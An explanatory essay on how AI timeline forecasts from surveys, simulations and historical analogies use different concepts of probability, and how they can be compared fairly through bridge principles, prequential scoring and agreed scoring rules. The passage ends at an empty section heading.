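# Comparing forecasts from competing models that define probability differently

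## What the probabilities in AI forecasts can mean

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the probability that machines will reach some level of ability by a certain year, such as matching people at most intellectual work. Survey researchers collect these probabilities from AI scientists, modelling groups compute them from trends in hardware and software, and some forecasters reason from the history of earlier technologies. Readers naturally compare the results because they are all written as percentages. However, forecasters do not all mean the same thing by a probability, and whether the comparison makes sense depends on what each one means.

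Three people can each say there is a 30% chance of advanced AI by 2035 and mean different things. A modeller might mean that advanced AI arrived by 2035 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs of a computer simulation they wrote, with inputs varied between runs. An AI researcher with no simulation might mean how sure she feels after years in the field. A historian might mean that, of twenty technologies engineers once thought were within reach, six arrived within a comparable number of years.

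The researcher, the historian and the modeller would certainly enter the same figure on a form. But suppose a large laboratory announces that it is giving up AI research. The researcher may drop to 25% immediately. The historian still has six technologies out of twenty, because the news doesn't change the past, and the modeller still has 3,000 runs until somebody edits the simulation. Figures that respond so differently to the same news probably don't measure the same thing.

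### What a probability can measure

Philosophers have not agreed on what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) groups the main answers under three concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The physical concept has several versions, and the most relevant here are long-run frequency and physical chance.

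On the frequency view, a probability is a share of cases. John Venn, who developed the view in the nineteenth century, discussed the proportions of male and female births and concluded that the probability is the proportion. Physical chance is a tendency in a set-up. On some accounts it exists even for a single trial, so one radium atom has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years whether or not anyone observes another. Evidential support is a relation between a claim and the facts that bear on it. The geological record makes a major earthquake in California probable this decade, and it could do so even if every Californian were sure there wouldn't be one. Credence is one person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone in Canberra who would pay at most 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains this week has a credence in rain of about 0.6.

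The frequency view is hard to apply to AI because advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. The historian avoids this problem by placing AI in a wider class of technologies, but then the answer depends on the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants his probability of living to 80 and finds one rate for males, another for non-smokers and another for philosophy professors. Likewise, the historian could get one rate from twenty energy technologies and a different rate from twenty computing technologies, and the frequency view doesn't determine which to use.

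The modeller's figure is harder to classify. It is a frequency among simulation runs, but somebody had to decide how often each input value would come up in those runs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes simulations of AI progress, said of his own part, "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results." The share of runs therefore comes from putting his credences about the inputs through a set of equations. Running the simulation more times would make the share more stable but would add no information about AI.

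None of this shows in the arithmetic. The standard rules, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability be negative, that the whole range of possibilities get 1, and that for two events which cannot both happen

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose each forecaster, having given 30% to arrival by the end of 2035, also gives 10% to arrival by 2030. Each must then give 20% to arrival from 2031 to 2035, and 70% to no arrival by the end of 2035. The modeller gets these figures by counting 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 runs, the historian by counting two, four and fourteen technologies, and the researcher by asking herself what odds she would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mass, length and volume also satisfy Kolmogorov's rules once the total is scaled to 1, and nobody takes them for probabilities. Checking that the figures add up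 can catch a forecaster in a contradiction, but it cannot show which concept of probability the forecaster has in mind.

Humphreys (1998), however, denies in *Probability, interpretations of* that the interpretations share one mathematical theory. He is best known for a puzzle about physical chance. A sick patient may have some tendency to test positive. It makes little sense to speak of a positive test's tendency to have come from a sick patient, yet the standard rules allow anyone to calculate one probability from the other. Infinite sequences raise a separate problem for frequencies. These difficulties limit the claim, but they don't affect the sums above, because a timeline forecast looks forward and adds up only a few periods.

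Some measures of uncertainty openly break the addition rule. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the observer might put the probability of a star at 1/3. Lohn recommends also stating what he calls Belief, which counts only the evidence in favour of a claim. Belief is 1/6 for a star and 2/6 for no star. These add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 represents ignorance about the hidden faces. Lohn argues that questions about AI risk involve far more of this ignorance than of the randomness in a roll. Two experts might both say 30%, one with plenty of evidence on each side and the other with almost none, and the single figure would not show the difference.

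### A model's number and a person's credence

Epistemic probability is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, or how confident a reasonable person should be in it. It can differ from credence because people misjudge evidence. If jurors are certain of a defendant's guilt on evidence that barely supports it, their credence is high but the epistemic probability is low. Most forecasters hope their credences are close to the epistemic probability, but nobody can measure it directly, and some philosophers doubt that the evidence always determines a single number.

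A model probability is something else again: the number a model outputs for an event, given the model's own assumptions, whether or not its authors believe that number. The qualification about assumptions matters a great deal. A simulation in which chip supply always grows smoothly contains no runs where a war closes the factories, and its 70% is a 70% for worlds without such a war. Anyone who wants to turn it into a credence must make room for the possibility that the model is wrong:

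credence = trust × model's number + (1 − trust) × number without the model

Here "trust" is the reader's probability that the model is sound enough to follow. Suppose a model gives 70%, and a reader who trusts it at 50% would estimate 20% without it. The reader's credence is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. If the model's output rose to 99%, the credence would rise only to 59.5%, because the reader's 20% estimate still has half the weight.

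Forecasters do make this correction, usually by intuition. The AI Futures Project's simulation gave a 70% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. (An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, thought those figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown unknowns. Readers cannot tell from the corrected figures alone how much a forecaster trusts the model. If the simulation's 2035 figure is taken as 90%, Halstead's figures fit someone who gives the model 80% weight and would otherwise say 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. They fit equally well someone who gives it 50% weight and would otherwise say 50% and 70%.

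His colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model, whose median date for a somewhat stronger coding system was December 2028. Lifland's own estimate was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, which shows that a model's published forecast can differ from what its author believes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right, but this is only weak evidence for his correction, because he was judging his own estimate before the milestone had been reached.

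### Timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters most often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Forecasts made or published in 2026 differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by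 2065. The median for superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, was 2047. These differences matter to regulators, who would have time to pass perhaps one law before AGI on Hassabis's forecast but about 25 years to prepare on the expert panel's median.

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In theory, AI systems good enough to do AI research would speed up the development of their successors, but forecasters disagree on how fast this would happen. The researchers interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "takeoff" and similar words in much the same way, but differed widely on when it would happen and how quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI could progress as much in two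 years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. Takeoff lengths also vary widely. When adjusting the simulation, Halstead had to correct for runs longer than five years and for runs shorter than six months, which could fit between two annual government budgets.

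### Three kinds of mismatch

This spread partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but it also arises because forecasts can concern different events, apply under different conditions or use different concepts of probability.

Forecasts can differ by decades when they define the event differently. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported the results of its latest round, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of every occupation being open to automation at 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, though differences in definition and wording probably account for part of it. Definitions of "AGI" also differ. Hassabis has proposed training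 a system on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional across non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. The institute also asked its panelists to forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than whether AGI would exist. It had made an error before over a question that had panelists predict one another's answers, and revised its report, according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

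Conditions are easier to overlook, because headlines leave them out. The median date of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of recognition by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it passes one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough, since the two medians may belong to different people. An earlier AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected forecasts for a world in which science continues undisrupted. The AI Futures Project now forecasts on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admits that it had been unclear about this, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming one thing while its documentation implied the other. If someone is willing to estimate how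 likely a condition is and what would happen without it, simple arithmetic can make the forecasts comparable.

No such sum can correct for forecasters meaning different things by probability. The problem arises even in a plain survey. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human control, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Both figures summarise the same credences, and neither need be the credence of anyone in the sample. With the three forecasters who say 30%, the most practical step is to ask what each of them actually believes. The modeller may give the simulation's 30% half the weight and 10% the other half, which makes 20%. The historian may think that AI attracts far more money than anything on the list of twenty, and go up to 40%. The researcher stays at 30%. In that case the three only appeared to agree,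 and on other questions forecasters who agree could just as easily give different figures. But asking everyone for a credence adopts the researcher's concept as the common measure, and a strict frequentist, who holds that a one-off event has no probability, can object that this choice settles the comparison in advance.

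## Whether any standard of comparison favours one side

Philosophers say that an argument begs the question when it assumes what it should prove. The strict frequentist makes this charge against anyone who compares AI forecasts by turning them all into credences. A modeller could make it too, if the standard were the historian's list of past technologies. In general form, the question-begging objection is that a comparison of two models uses a standard only one side accepts, and so assumes what it should test. It runs as follows:

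1. Comparing two models requires a standard.
2. Every standard uses some concept of probability.
3. The two models rest on different concepts of probability.
4. So every standard favours one of the models.

If this argument is right, nobody can show that a simulation forecasts AI better or worse than a historian does, so a government planning for 2035 has no basis for choosing between their forecasts.

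### Testing the premises

Someone could print two forecasts side by side without a standard of comparison, but anyone who calls one of them better must have some idea of what "better" means.

Some standards of comparison may not use a concept of probability. Suppose two forecasters each name the year in which an AI system will first pass some examination, and one misses by two years and the other by nine. We can tell who came closer without a theory of probability. Percentages are harder to score because a 30% forecast doesn't simply come true or turn out false. Still, a scorer can calculate a score from the 30% and the outcome without deciding what the 30% means.

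Only some pairs of models rest on different concepts of probability. The AI Futures Project's simulation and its forecasters' personal estimates all derive from credences, but the historian's count of past technologies does not. Different quantities can still be connected. For example, a driver who knows her speed can work out the distance from the time, or the reverse.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because "favours" can mean either using one side's concept or giving that side a better result than its forecasts deserve. A court that hears a dispute between a French company and an English one in English uses the English company's language, but it need not find for the English company. The objection needs a further premise, that a standard built on one side's concept also gives that side an undeserved advantage. Some standards do give one. For example,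 a rule that counts only forecasts backed by at least 1,000 simulation runs would exclude the AI researcher's forecasts before any outcome was known. A rule that rewards closeness to the outcome would not exclude them, even if a Bayesian (someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in) had invented it. The critic therefore has to show the bias in each standard separately.

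### Treating each model as a source of advice

A user can compare the models without adopting any one model's definition of probability by treating each as a source of advice. An investor, for example, can listen to an engineer and an accountant who work in very different ways. She needs to decide how confident to be in a profit if the engineer is right, how confident to be if the accountant is right, and how far to trust each. These are judgements of epistemic probability, and she can make them about any kind of advice.

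To do this with forecasting models she needs a bridge principle, a rule for how confident to be in an event on the supposition that a given model is right. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), proposed the best-known one, which he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x

Here C is the credence of a reasonable person who has no evidence yet, A is an event, and X is the proposition that the physical chance of A at a given time is x. E is any other evidence, provided it is "admissible", a condition with exceptions discussed below. The vertical bar means "supposing that". So a person who supposes that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

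Lewis called himself a subjectivist, but he believed in physical chance as well as credence and thought science needed both. He supported the principle with a questionnaire about a coin that somebody will toss at noon. In one question, someone knows that the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses but remains sure that its chance of heads this time is 50%. Lewis answered that she should still be 50% confident in heads, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. He accepted that it might be unreasonable to stay sure the coin was fair after 86 heads, but thought one could still ask what a person who did so should believe about the next toss. He compared this to a moral code that forbids robbery but also tells robbers to rob only the rich.

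The principle also covers people who don't know the chance. In Lewis's last question someone is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should then be

0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

The calculation for hypotheses about the coin also works for models of AI progress. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two models of whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of next year. One gives 70% and the other 20%, so her credence is 45%. If AI reaches the milestone, her weight on the first model rises from 50% to 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78%. If it doesn't, her weight on that model falls to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. The modellers don't have to agree with her or with each other about what a probability is. One might have counted simulation runs, for example, and the other past technologies.

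This is a useful way to compare models, but Lewis's principle doesn't justify all of it. He was writing about physical chance, which he expressly distinguished from frequency, and a share of simulation runs isn't a chance in his sense either. Extending the principle to a simulation makes sense only if the modeller chose inputs according to how plausible they were. If she instead ran every combination of inputs once to see what could happen, the milestone might occur in 70% of the runs. That share wouldn't justify 70% confidence, because adding more fast-growth settings would raise it without any new evidence about AI.

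The condition on evidence matters too. If a reliable witness reports after noon that the coin fell heads, Lewis thinks one should be nearly certain of heads, even though the chance just before noon was 50%. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. Similarly, an insider might tell an AI forecaster that a laboratory has already passed the milestone, and then she should ignore the model that gives it 20%.

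More often, a model is out of date. Lewis thought that chances change over time, and illustrated this with a visitor to a labyrinth who tosses a coin at every turning. At 11:00 the visitor might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30, after some bad turns, the chance might be 26%, and by 11:45, after some good ones, 78%. Relying on an old simulation after a large laboratory has quit AI research is like using the 11:00 figure at 11:30.

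Vranas recounts in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* (2002) that Lewis concluded in 1994 that a "New Principle" should replace the formula, though Vranas argues that the original can stand. The difficulty arises when a forecast already allows for the possibility that the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks her theory is 80% likely to be right, and gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance if it is right and 50% if it is wrong. She publishes 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. A reader who supposes that her theory is right should use 25%, not 30%, and the New Principle makes this correction. The same mistake is easy to make with AI forecasts. Halstead's adjusted figures already allow for unknown unknowns, so a reader who discounts them because the simulation might be wrong could be allowing for the same uncertainty twice.

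A strict frequentist may object that the reader's equal weights on the two models are meaningless because they are credences. If he only dislikes calling a degree of confidence a "probability", he can use another word. If he refuses to put any weight on any model, this reply won't persuade him, but he also has no obvious way to use AI forecasts in a decision.

More fundamentally, a critic can ask why the same kind of link between chance and rational expectation should hold for two theories that differ on what probability is. Lewis admitted that he had not defended his answers to his questionnaire and hoped readers would find them obviously right. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *From Chance to Credence* that Lewis expected any theory of chance to explain why knowing the chance should limit what a person can rationally expect.

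### A precedent from physics

Physicists and philosophers have faced an extreme version of this problem since 1957, when Hugh Everett published what became the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The problem doesn't depend on the physics, so a box with a button and a lamp can illustrate it. According to one theory, each press of the button has a 90% chance of turning the lamp red and a 10% chance of turning it green. According to the other, each press splits the world into two real branches, and one copy of the experimenter sees red while another sees green. This second theory assigns each branch a number called a weight, 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green, instead of a chance.

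Mass and length can obey Kolmogorov's rules without being probabilities, so obeying those rules isn't enough to make the weights probabilities. Suppose the experimenter presses the button 100 times and sees red 90 times. This is good evidence for a 90% chance of red rather than, say, 50%. But on the many-worlds theory, every possible sequence, including 100 greens in a row, occurs for some copy of her, so it isn't obvious that 90 reds support the theory at all.

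It is a mistake to give an outcome probability 1 on the many-worlds theory just because it is certain to appear in some branch. Red and green would then both have probability 1. Suppose the experimenter starts out equally confident in the two theories. If she sees red, her confidence in many worlds becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. If she sees green, it becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. She therefore knows before pressing the button that her confidence will rise. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), calls this method Naive Conditionalization and rejects it as absurd.

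The failure also shows that the question-begging objection is sometimes right, since a natural-looking standard here favours one side in the damaging sense. Anyone can detect this particular bias in advance by working out how each possible outcome would affect each theory and checking whether one theory gains from all of them.

Greaves and Wayne Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, set out to do better. They wanted an account of evidence that covers both kinds of theory and doesn't presuppose that any branching theory is correct. Greaves's earlier paper shows how such an account can work, using a pair of matching bridges:

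weight on red in decisions, supposing the chance theory = chance of red

weight on red in decisions, supposing the many-worlds theory = branch weight of red

On the chance theory, the number on the left is an ordinary credence. On the many-worlds theory it can't be one, because the experimenter is sure that both branches will exist. Greaves interprets it as how much the experimenter cares, when she places a bet, about the copy of herself who will see red. The experimenter then updates on what she sees as if both numbers were credences.

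The experimenter could divide her confidence equally among the 90% chance theory, many worlds and a third theory, on which there is only one world and the chance of red is 50%. After one red, she has about 39% in the 90% chance theory, 39% in many worlds and 22% in the third theory. After one green, she would instead have about 14%, 14% and 71%. Each observation raises or lowers her confidence in the 90% chance theory and many worlds equally, so neither wins automatically. No number of presses could favour one of these two over the other, and Greaves doesn't claim otherwise. Similarly, if two AI models give the same figures on every question anyone can check, no observation can favour one over the other, however differently their developers interpret the figures.

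To explain why anyone should bet according to branch weights, Greaves and Myrvold start from a person's preferences among bets. They use a decision theory, developed by Leonard Savage, Bruno de Finetti and others, that assumes nothing about physics. If someone would rather have a prize attached to red than to green, and her preferences are consistent with one another, we can work out from them how much weight she puts on each colour. This works whether she thinks red is likelier or cares more about the copy of herself who sees it. Greaves and Myrvold argue that if her preferences also meet some reasonable constraints, she will learn about branch weights from observed frequencies just as she would learn about chances.

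Critics think the bridge for branch weights begs the question. Adrian Kent, in *One world versus many* (2009), describes a multiverse whose branches have weights that are irrelevant to forming or confirming theories. He argues that the existence of weights doesn't give them any bearing on evidence, so anyone who simply assigns them that role has assumed what was in dispute. The philosopher David Albert objects that a person who bets by branch weights is looking after the branches she cares about most, which has "nothing whatsoever to do with guessing" what will occur. Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault report Albert's objection in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics* (2014) and add their own. They accept that data could refute Greaves and Myrvold's scheme, but complain that the scheme explains nothing. If the lamp had come up red half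 the time, its defenders could have changed the weights to 0.5 and kept the rest of the theory.

There is a similar dispute over the philosopher Simon Saunders's claim that the Principal Principle can be derived for branch weights. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) argues that his reasoning presupposes the principle. On the other side, *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) argues that if there is a problem here, every theory of chance has it, and credits Greaves and Myrvold with treating branching and non-branching theories evenhandedly. Schwarz may help the defenders by comparing parts of a multiverse to islands where coins behave differently, including some where they always land heads. Islanders want to know the regularities of their own island, and on his view the branch weights describe those regularities.

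The defenders seem to be right about question-begging. There is no generally accepted proof that chance should guide belief, and Lewis didn't offer one. If both theories need an unproved assumption of the same form to link probability to belief, granting it to both gives neither an advantage. This doesn't show that either assumption is sound, so Kent's worry remains. Greaves assumes that branch weights should guide action, and argues only that if they should, they can also bear on evidence.

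AI forecasters have an easier problem, because none of them thinks that AGI will both arrive and fail to arrive by 2035, so Albert's complaint doesn't apply to them. Kent's complaint does apply, because the share of simulation runs that produce an outcome can fail to measure how likely it is, as it did for the modeller who ran every combination of inputs once. The complaint about adjustable weights also applies. A modeller who retunes her inputs after every surprise will always match the record, so the match is no evidence that her next forecast will be accurate.

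### Judging only the numbers and the outcomes

The statistician Philip Dawid (not the Richard Dawid who wrote with Thébault) developed an approach that needs no bridge. He called it prequential in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), and *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* explains that the word combines "probabilistic" or "predictive" with "sequential". The approach turns any method into a series of forecasts, each made before its outcome is known, and checks how well they do. *Prequential Analysis*, a summary of the approach, points out that no observation ever contributes to its own forecast, so a method can't look good merely by fitting data it has already seen. This solves the problem of the modeller who retunes her inputs, provided she publishes each forecast before its outcome is known.

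Dawid and Vladimir Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), state the weak prequential principle that a test of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p₁ for an event, sees the outcome x₁ (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then announces p₂, sees x₂, and so on. A test obeys the principle if anyone can calculate its result from that list alone. One such test requires the average of x − p to approach zero as the list grows. If she gives five events probabilities of 80%, 60%, 30%, 90% and 40%, the forecasts add up to 3, so the average is zero if exactly three of the events happen.

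The principle leads Dawid and Vovk to rule out tests that depend on forecasts that were never issued. Suppose two weather forecasters both gave a 50% chance of rain on Monday. Monday was dry, and both then gave 30% for Tuesday. If Monday had been wet, the first would have given 90% for Tuesday, while the second would still have given 30%. On Sunday, the first forecaster's method therefore implied a 60% chance of rain on Tuesday, and the second's implied 30%. A test that used those Sunday figures could give the two forecasters different marks, although they had issued the same forecasts. Ordinary significance levels usually violate the principle too, because they depend on probabilities for outcomes that never occurred.

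A frequentist can accept the principle because it lets him compare stated proportions with observed ones. He can also justify the test of average gaps in frequentist terms, without referring to anyone's degree of belief. If outcomes follow some probability distribution and the forecaster uses the same one, the average gap will go to zero with probability 1. Dawid and Vovk note that this holds for any distribution.

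A Bayesian can accept the principle because Bayesian updating already obeys it. If AI reaches the milestone to which the two models gave 70% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 70 / 20 = 3.5. Someone who started with even odds on the models would then have odds of 3.5 to 1 for the first, which is the same 78% as before. This calculation uses only the issued forecasts, the outcome and the starting odds, not what either model would have forecast if events had gone differently. A frequentist can leave out the starting odds and report the 3.5 as a measure of relative performance. It is also the factor by which a gambler's money would have grown if she had used the first model's probabilities to bet at odds that were fair according to the second model.

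Dawid and Vovk show that many such tests can be justified without assuming that any underlying probability distribution exists. They treat forecasting as a game between a Forecaster, Nature and a Statistician, and a test is valid if the Statistician has a winning strategy. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid asks what it means for a probabilistic theory to describe the world well. He bases his answer on what the mathematician Émile Borel called the single law of chance, which says roughly that an event of extremely small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen. If a model gives an event picked out in advance one chance in a billion and the event happens, someone who accepts this law can reject the model, whatever its author meant by "one in a billion".

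So the premise that every standard uses some concept of probability is false in the sense the objection needs. A prequential test does require a forecaster who gives an event 90% to accept that its failure to occur counts against her more than it would if she had given 60%. But anyone who rejects this, whether frequentist or Bayesian, has not really made a forecast.

The principle is seriously limited for forecasts of advanced AI because it needs outcomes. "AGI by 2035" will supply only one, probably too late to help anybody prepare. Forecasters can instead give probabilities for questions that resolve sooner, but success on those questions is evidence about AGI only if similar reasoning lies behind both sets of forecasts. Checking this requires looking at how the forecasters reached their numbers, which a prequential test excludes by design, so short-range forecasts can be scored fairly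 without settling the disagreement about 2035.

### What the two sides can agree on in advance

The choice of questions can still favour one side. Suppose a simulation that extrapolates AI test scores competes with a historian who studies how quickly businesses adopt new machines. If the organiser asks twenty questions about test scores and none about adoption, the simulation will probably do better. The frequentist and the Bayesian could both object to this, because the bias doesn't depend on how they define probability. A simple remedy is for each side to write ten of the questions.

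The choice of scoring rule can also decide which forecaster wins. Suppose a bold forecaster gives 99% to the correct answer on nine questions and 1% on the tenth, while a cautious one gives 65% to the correct answer on all ten. One reasonable rule adds up the squared shortfalls from 100%, with a lower total being better. The bold forecaster wins under this rule, scoring 0.98 to the cautious one's 1.23. Another reasonable rule multiplies the probabilities each gave to the correct answers, with a higher product being better. The cautious forecaster then wins, by about 0.013 to 0.009. Both rules satisfy the prequential principle, so it does not settle which to use.

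The result also depends on the starting weight each model gets. A likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favour of the first model raises a starting weight of 50% to 78%, but a starting weight of 10% only to 28%. Two people who began with those weights would agree about the evidence and still disagree about which model is probably right. Greaves mentions a common criticism of Bayesian methods, that they turn all the interesting questions into questions about which starting weights are rational, and that criticism applies here. The two sides can avoid some of the dispute by publishing the ratio and letting readers supply their own weights.

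The two sides can agree on the questions and the scoring rule before they know any outcomes, when neither can be sure which choice will help it. If they can't agree on a scoring rule, they can use both and declare a winner only if the same model comes out ahead under each. By that test, the bold and cautious forecasters would have tied. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good test, since both sides may overlook the same important question, but it prevents the loser from claiming that the winner imposed the standard. If a forecaster rejects every proposed question and scoring rule, no outcome can count against the forecast, and a government has little reason to rely on it.

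## Establishing what each forecast claims

A fair choice of questions and scoring rule won't help two sides who are forecasting different things, and published AI forecasts are often unclear about what they claim. A headline such as "40% by 2050" might report how often a simulation reached some level of computing power, or how a panel of experts expects its own members to vote. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

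1. What is the event, and who decides whether it has happened?
2. What does the forecaster take for granted?
3. Why is the range of dates as wide as it is?
4. Would the forecaster bet at the published number?

### Asking the four questions

How a forecast defines an event can affect its probability more than the deadline does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast AI progress and possible catastrophes. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, using the definition from the forecasting website Metaculus. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 in a survey at the end of the tournament, where the institute defined AGI as cheap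 AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The second definition is more demanding, and the probability was about half as high despite the extra 22 years.

The choice of judge can also change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of experts, and its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) originally gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would pick "rapid" in 2030, out of three descriptions of progress. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives the example that a forecast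 that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is her best answer if the institute penalises the square of her error. If it penalises the absolute error, her best answer is 20%, the share in the more likely case. So the same belief can produce 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring. The institute has since corrected its wording, but nobody can recover what the panelists believed from the published figure. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said he misread the question.

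Forecasters' assumptions can vary even within one survey. AI Impacts assumed that science would continue undisrupted in its question about automating tasks, but not in its question about occupations. A forecast also depends on when it was made. The tournament closed in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so its probabilities are based on the evidence available then.

A range of dates can be wide for several reasons. Modellers are unsure of inputs such as how fast spending will grow, so they vary them between runs. They may also be unsure which equations to use, but a range produced with only one set of equations doesn't reflect that doubt. In a survey, part of the width comes from disagreement among respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that AI Impacts gets three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fits a smooth curve to each person's answers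 and averages the curves. The average probability of a milestone by 2050 would be 50% if every respondent said 50%. It would also be 50% if half said 0% and half said 100%, though half of them would then be badly wrong.

One way to tell whether a probability is only a model's output or also a forecaster's credence (how likely they actually think the event is) is to ask whether they would bet at those odds. In 2023, Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a model that gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 at its default settings. (Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) Epoch also warned readers not to take the outputs as its authors' overall views, so presumably they wouldn't all bet at 70%. The bet can be imaginary, which avoids two problems with a real one: few people want to wait until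 2050 for their winnings, and money may be worth less to them in a transformed economy. It is simpler to ask what they would pay for a ticket that wins if transformative AI arrives by 2050, supposing somebody could look up the answer today.

The table below applies the questions to six well-known forecasts. Two of them estimate how much computing power transformative AI will need and when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model (2020) estimates this by analogy with the human brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that Epoch's Direct Approach relies on measurements of language models instead.

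| Forecast | Event | Taken for granted | Source of the spread | Would they bet at the number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Developers can afford to train transformative AI | Brains are a fair guide to the computing power needed | Cotra's weights on rival comparisons with biology; input ranges | Partly: the weights are her own judgement, but the framework may be wrong |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Developers can afford to train a language model that writes science as scientists do | Trends in language models hold far beyond the sizes tested | Input ranges | No, by Epoch's own account |
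| AI Futures models | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coders | No government slows AI down | Input ranges that the forecasters guessed | Not at the raw output; they publish personal forecasts as well |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted (tasks only) | Each respondent's doubts, and disagreement among respondents | Respondents might bet at their own answers, but the average may be nobody's view |
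| Metaculus | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including robotics | The tests capture general intelligence | Users' doubts, and disagreement among users | Users stake their scores on their own forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (2026) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | For the median date, that this happens before 2100 | Panelists' doubts, and disagreement among panelists | Panelists might bet at their own answers; the median may combine different people's |

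No two rows describe the same event. The AI Futures Project is the only modelling group here that regularly publishes personal forecasts alongside its model. In a 2026 update, for example, it reported that Kokotajlo had moved his own median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of AI systems.

### One group of forecasters, two answers

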